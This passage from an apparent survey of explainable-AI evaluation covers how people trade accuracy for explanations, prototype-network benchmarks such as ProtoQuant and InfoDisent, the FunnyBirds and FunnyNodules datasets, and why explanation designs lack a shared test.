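People still wanted explanations, and on average would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses or 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. Because they often believed wrong predictions, this preference could lead them to accept a less accurate model without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

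### Designs without a shared test

Other recent comparisons mostly cover a single family of designs. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) covers ProtoPNet and two of its successors. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) used the test that changes an image outside the displayed box. The similarity scores of their transformer-based model fell by 0.07%, compared with 23.7% for ProtoPNet. Their table should be read with care because most of its ProtoTree figures are identical to its ProtoPNet figures and differ from the ProtoTree figures in the original benchmark.

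The same test also shows why one score isn't enough. InfoDisent, another prototype model, had very stable matches, with similarity scores that fell by just 0.11%, but its accuracy dropped from 83.7% to 67.2%.

FunnyBirds is still in use, but *ConEx* (2026) applies it only to post-hoc methods. *FunnyNodules* (2025) provides artificial medical images for similar tests. It evaluates several models with built-in explanations, but only to demonstrate the dataset, not to rank them.

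No shared test compares these image models with rule lists that defer to a black box, text classifiers that select words, TED, models that write sentences, or large language models that explain themselves. The comparisons above also leave out self-explaining networks and hypernetworks for tables. Researchers have tested most of these designs against post-hoc methods or closely related designs, but not against each other.

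The designs are hard to compare because they use different kinds of data and because some scores don't suit every kind of explanation. FunnyBirds needs an importance value for every part. LIME, in the version that Hesse and colleagues used, only marks regions as important or not, so they gave it 0 for both correctness and contrastivity. Its mean score was about 0.3, although its completeness reached 0.91. A TED reason such as "promotion lag" or a rule that covers a loan applicant would have the same problem even if it were faithful. Simulatability is easier to apply across designs because it works with a map, a rule or a sentence, but it would still need a task that all the models can perform.
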